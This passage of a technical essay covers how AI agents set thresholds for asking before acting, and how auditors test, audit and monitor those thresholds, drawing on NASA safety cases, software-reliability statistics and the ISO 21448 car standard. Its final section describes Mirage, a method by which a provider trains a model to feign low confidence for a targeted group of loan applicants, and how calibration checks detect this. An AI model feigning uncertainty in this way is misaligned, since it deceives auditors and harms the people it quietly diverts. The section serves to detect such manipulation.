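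The values in such a reward imply a threshold for asking, which may not be the one the designer wants. *PACT* (2026) trains a household robot with a reward of 1 for rightly acting alone, 1 − c for a necessary question, −c for an unnecessary one and −1 for failing to ask when it should. If x is the chance that a question is necessary, asking earns x − c on average and acting earns 1 − 2x. The robot should therefore ask only when x is above (1 + c)/3, which is one in three even when c is 0. That threshold may suit tidying a kitchen, but to make the robot ask at a 2% chance when c is 0.1, the designer would have to raise the penalty for failing to ask from 1 to 53.

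### Unfamiliar situations and pessimistic rewards

A developer might also reward an agent for asking in unfamiliar situations. A fixed bonus would be risky, because the agent would earn it whether or not the answer helped, and could learn to ask about everything. The developer could instead reward only results and use a separate rule to decide when the agent asks. *When to ASK* (2026) takes this approach with an agent that crosses a frozen lake on a grid and earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The agent consults a language model when its uncertainty is high, including on maps it was not trained on. Like the other tests of familiarity, this rule would miss a shared volume that looks ordinary.

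Pessimistic reward models add a margin in a different way. A reward model predicts which outputs people prefer, and like any proxy score it can overrate some of them. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) sample several outputs, select the one with the highest score, and train the reward model to lower that score relative to the score of a reference policy, while still predicting the human preferences in its data. An output therefore keeps a high score only if the data support it. In a summarisation test, selecting outputs with the pessimistic model raised the share that beat human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%.

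Xu and colleagues did not study asking or abstaining. In an agent, such a model might lower the scores of actions that people have rarely rated but barely change the score for asking, so the agent would ask more often before unusual actions. It would not help if the agent were about to delete a shared volume that looked like hundreds of others whose deletion people had approved.

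## Auditing a threshold

A developer who has set or trained a threshold still has to convince other people that it is a good one. As with thresholds inferred from language models, the number alone doesn't show how much of the caution comes from the harm of a mistake and how much from a safety margin. For example, a maintenance agent that deletes idle volumes when it is at least 99.9% sure that deletion is right may be treating a wrong deletion as 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, with no margin. It may also be treating a wrong deletion as only 200 times as bad, with four-fifths of the permitted risk held back as a margin. The team should therefore state the ratio and the margin separately.

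| Declaration | Example for the deletion agent | What an auditor can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Asking 1, leaving the volume 2, wrong deletion 200 | Past losses, and the time owners spend on questions |
| Limit on total risk | 0.5% | The costs (1/200) |
| Margin | 0.4 percentage points, from a margin ratio of 4 | Records of surprises, and histories of similar systems |
| Limit on known risk | 0.1%, which gives the 99.9% threshold | Tests of when the agent asks |
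| Scope | One hosting company, with a fixed model and tools | Logs and records of changes |

### NASA's safety cases

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes NASA's version, the risk-informed safety case, which sets out claims about the system, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two.

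NASA sets a maximum tolerable probability of losing the crew. The safety case that a spacecraft meets this limit consists of two claims: that the known risk is below a stricter limit, and that the gap between the two limits is wide enough to cover unknown and underestimated causes. For the deletion agent, the first claim would be that the known risk is at most 0.1%, and the second that omitted and underestimated factors add no more than 0.4 percentage points.

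The company that provides the spacecraft argues the first claim, that the spacecraft meets the stricter limit, while the NASA programme that set this limit has to show the second, that the margin is adequate. The same division would suit agents, because a developer who wants its agent to ask less often has a reason to choose a small margin. Tests and risk models can support the first claim, but the second relies on the history of similar systems and on how much weight managers give to safety.

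NASA expects a system to meet the limit and also to be as safe as reasonably practicable. If a 48-hour recovery period for deleted volumes costs almost nothing, the team should add one even if the agent already meets its limit.

Everett, Dezfuli and Youngblood (2022), in *Modernizing NASA's Space Flight Safety and Mission Success (S&MS) Assurance Framework*, propose a longer list of claims. One is that the provider understands the boundaries and assumptions of its assessment, including operating limits and staff training. They would let providers choose their own methods, subject to independent review. For an agent, the boundaries would include the model version, the tools and the hosting company, and a change to any of them would reopen the case.

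### Why testing cannot establish very low risks

Suppose an auditor wants assurance that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 actions. The 3/n bound requires about 300,000 actions without any serious harm. A team that checks ten deletions a month would need 2,500 years, and one that checks 1,000 a day would need ten months. Even an agent ten times safer than required has a 26% chance of failing the test.

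If a harm occurs, the team will probably fix the cause and want to restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an earlier result that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. With one failure, the bound requires about 474,000 trials in total, so a failure on the 50,000th leaves 424,000 to go. But under this simple bound, restarting takes longer if the failure comes after about 175,000 trials. An auditor could require whichever option takes more trials.

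Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the general argument about software. They consider a program that fails at random at a constant rate, and an observer with no prior opinion about that rate. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, its chance of running for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failing, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of running for another million. For an even chance of running for a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini quote a similar requirement for airliners, less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, although it excluded software faults.

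Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Programmers also can't easily add a safety margin, because software usually fails from a particular combination of events rather than from too high a measurable load.

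In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

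These figures use only the test results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), replies with conservative Bayesian inference, which also uses what the assessor had reason to believe before the tests. The assessor doesn't have to give a probability to every possible failure rate. It is enough to state a confidence θ that the rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. The method then considers every set of prior beliefs consistent with that statement and uses the least favourable one. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a required bound p is at least

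θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

This answer applies to a system that either just meets the target or just misses the bound. If an assessor is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million clean miles are enough to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. If the assessor's initial confidence is only 10%, it takes 476 million. With the same beliefs about an agent, showing that it meets the bound of 1 in 100,000 would take about 75,000 clean actions at 90% initial confidence or 519,000 at 10%, compared with 300,000 from testing alone.

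Much therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. For an agent, this might be a small program that blocks deletion of anything that has no separate backup. A good record with earlier products is weaker evidence than it may seem. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper, a developer whose eight previous agents all met their targets could claim about 90% for the next. But this holds only if the new agent is comparable to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

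Clean trials may also reflect easy conditions. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied an assessor who is unsure whether trials are independent. In their example, worst-case confidence in the system first rises as clean trials accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to suggest that conditions were persistently favourable. An auditor should therefore want trials from different periods and kinds of work, not just many trials.

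### Testing the margin

Ordinary tests measure how often an agent is wrong. To test whether it allows for missing information, an auditor can hide a known factor and check whether the agent asks more often. Suppose the documentation for two groups of volumes includes a page stating that production uses separate storage, and the auditor removes that page for the second group. If the agent asks in 12% of cases in the first group and 31% in the second, with 400 volumes in each, the difference is far too large to be chance. If it asks in 12% of cases in both, it probably doesn't respond to the missing information.

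If the auditor shares some volumes without changing anything the agent can see, the factor is completely hidden and the rate of asking can't change. As with the identical-looking volumes earlier, the auditor should instead compare the total loss from the agent's decisions with the loss from asking every time.

A more direct test varies the record of past surprises. The auditor shows the agent the same volume twice, once with a log in which 2% of similar deletions went wrong for reasons nobody had foreseen, and once with a log in which only 0.1% did. If the known risk is 0.2% and the limit is 0.5%, the agent should ask in the first case and delete in the second. An agent that behaves the same way in both cases isn't using the record. Because models can learn to recognise the style of a test, the auditor should adapt real cases and keep them unpublished.

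In a stakes test, the auditor changes only the loss from an error. The paired benchmarks described earlier often changed something else too, or described the greater danger only in words. A better method is to remove a real backup from a test system and confirm that the agent has seen that it is gone. The auditor then presents cases with different stated risks and finds the highest risk, r, at which the agent still acts.

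Testing at two levels of loss can reveal a margin as well as a threshold. If the agent subtracts a fixed margin m from the risk that the cost rule permits, then

r = c/L − m,

where c is the cost of asking and L the loss from an error. Suppose the agent acts up to a risk of 1.6% when L is 50 and 0.6% when L is 100. The two equations give c = 1 and m = 0.4 percentage points. If the agent had no margin, doubling the loss would halve r from 2% to 1%.

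A margin ratio doesn't show up this way, because it divides r by the same amount at every level of loss. The auditor can detect it only if the team has declared its costs.

### Reviewing what the agent did alone

People see the cases an agent escalates, but may never look at those in which it acted alone. An auditor should have people check a random sample of the unescalated cases, chosen without any influence from the agent. A single sample could miss important actions that are rare. If 1% of an agent's actions are deletions, a sample of 600 will contain about six, so the auditor should sample deletions separately. The auditor should also wait long enough for delayed harm to appear.

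Some of the agent's questions are also worth checking, although it can be harder to establish whether the agent needed to ask. As Salako and Muhammad point out about cars, a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. A reviewer has to work out what the action would have done, perhaps by trying it on a copy of the system with the same hidden connections.

### Monitoring in use

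Once the agent is in use, the team should log every surprise. Each entry should include the factor responsible, the harm it did or nearly did, the environment, and the versions of the model and tools.

An assessor's confidence in a monitor can depend heavily on whether the log records the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a self-driving car's monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In one example with a very low failure rate, the monitor fails once after a long clean run. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 1,000 times as many further clean trials to regain confidence as one whose log records only "failure". With weaker prior evidence, no number of clean trials is enough. Both assessors reason as cautiously as their model allows, but the one with the vaguer log reaches a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

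The team can justify a smaller margin if new kinds of surprise become rarer. To reduce the deletion agent's margin from 0.4 to 0.1 percentage points, it could require 3,000 deletions without a new kind of harmful factor, since 3/3,000 is 0.1%. It should decide in advance when to start counting, because a team that waits for any clean run of 3,000 will eventually get one even if the rate is too high. The known kinds must also occur no more often than the model predicts, because the margin also covers known causes that the model underestimates.

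The recorded rate can fall even when surprises are as common as before, for example because reviewers have lost interest. The team can test for this by planting known surprises and counting how many the reviewers log. If they log only 12 of 20, the true rate may be about 1.7 times the recorded one. Rare factors can also remain after the common ones have gone. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

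When the model or task changes, the team has to decide how much of the old record still counts. Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car with 69 million clean miles, enough to meet the required bound before the change. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more clean miles, and at 80%, about 170 million. This last figure exceeds the original requirement because the assessor no longer has direct grounds for 90% confidence that the new version meets the ambitious target. For an agent with a new language model, 99% confidence would be hard to justify, so the team should normally restore the full margin.

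Conditions can also change without notice. A sequential test checks for this after every reviewed action instead of waiting for a fixed sample. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, a common version, keeps a running score that never goes below zero. To detect a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 2%, the team adds ln(0.02/0.005), or 1.39, for each error and subtracts 0.015 for each correct action. It investigates when the score reaches 4.

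The alarm will go off if four errors occur with no more than about 100 correct actions between the first and last. If the error rate stays at 0.5%, it will give a false alarm about once in 10,000 checks. If the agent moves to a company where 5% of its deletions are wrong, the alarm will go off after about 80 checks on average. By then the agent will have made about four wrong deletions if people check every deletion, but about 40 if they check one in ten. The team should therefore check every irreversible action for a while after a known change.

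### How the car industry handles unknown hazards

Car makers already have a procedure with many of these parts. ISO 21448 (2022), the SOTIF standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a sensor cannot interpret an unusual scene. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to reduce the risk from those that are hazardous and unknown. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the risk from a group of scenarios depends on how often they occur and how much harm they do, as well as on how many there are.

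Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) summarise the steps in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The manufacturer identifies hazards and sets an acceptance criterion for how much remaining risk is reasonable. After any design changes, it plans its tests, evaluates the known hazardous scenarios, then looks for unknown ones through real-world driving and long-term fleet tests. Before recommending release, it must argue that the remaining risk meets the criterion. The 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring after release, which includes checking whether the original risk estimate was accurate.

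Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, where the hazard is a car that brakes for no reason. The car should do this no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The manufacturer takes the collision rate from traffic statistics and can set a stricter limit by dividing the rate by a safety factor. For example, if human drivers cause one such collision every 2 million kilometres and the safety factor is 2, the car may brake needlessly at most once every 4 million. To show this by the zero-failure bound, it would have to drive 12 million kilometres without braking needlessly. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce this testing and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

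A shared volume is an unknown hazard for the deletion agent until somebody finds one. It is then a known hazard, and a reliable check for shared storage can make it harmless. The search for other unknown factors has to continue in real work, because a test environment contains only the connections that somebody put there.

A single limit may not suit every situation. *When and How Severely* (2026) applies ISO 21448 to an AI driving model and finds that a single limit on sensor noise was too strict in four of six scenarios. It proposes a separate noise limit for each scenario, plus a limit on how often severe failures occur. An agent's team could set different limits for deletions, payments and messages if it has enough evidence for each.

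### Feigned uncertainty

An audit that checks only for reckless actions would miss an agent that abstains for its provider's benefit. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Openly refusing them might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender has its model report uncertainty about them and sends them through a burdensome review. Many give up without being formally rejected.

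Rabanser and colleagues show how a provider could do this with a training method they call Mirage. Outside a chosen group, the model trains normally. Inside the group, it learns to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, with slightly more on the right one. If there are C possible answers, the right one gets

ε + (1 − ε)/C,

and each of the others gets (1 − ε)/C. With two answers and ε = 0.2, the model gives 60% to the right answer and 40% to the wrong one. It still chooses correctly, but a confidence of 60% is low enough to trigger abstention.

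An experiment on loan data targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. The model's accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% afterwards, so an audit of accuracy would have missed the manipulation. But the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy across all applicants rose from 0.009 to 0.029.

That average is still small because the group made up only 2% of the cases. Rabanser and colleagues therefore sort predictions by confidence and check the gap separately at each level. In the range Mirage targeted, the gap was 0.11. Their method also uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the lender prove that the results came from its committed model without revealing the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, but more than five minutes for a large image model.

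The check works only if the auditor's data include enough people from the affected group. Rabanser and colleagues treat a bad result as a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove dishonesty, since models can be badly calibrated by accident.

Declaring the margin separately also helps auditors check calibration. If a developer lowers the agent's reported confidence to allow for omitted factors, and those factors are absent from the auditor's data, an honest margin will look like feigned uncertainty. The developer can instead raise the threshold and leave the estimate alone, so that the auditor can check both.

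A provider could also report honest confidence but quietly apply a stricter threshold to some people. The agent would still be perfectly calibrated, so the auditor has to compare how it treats different people at the same level of confidence. Suppose a customer-service agent completes sales at 95% confidence but escalates refunds at 99%, with similar amounts at stake. The provider should have to show why a wrong refund is at least five times as costly as a wrong sale.
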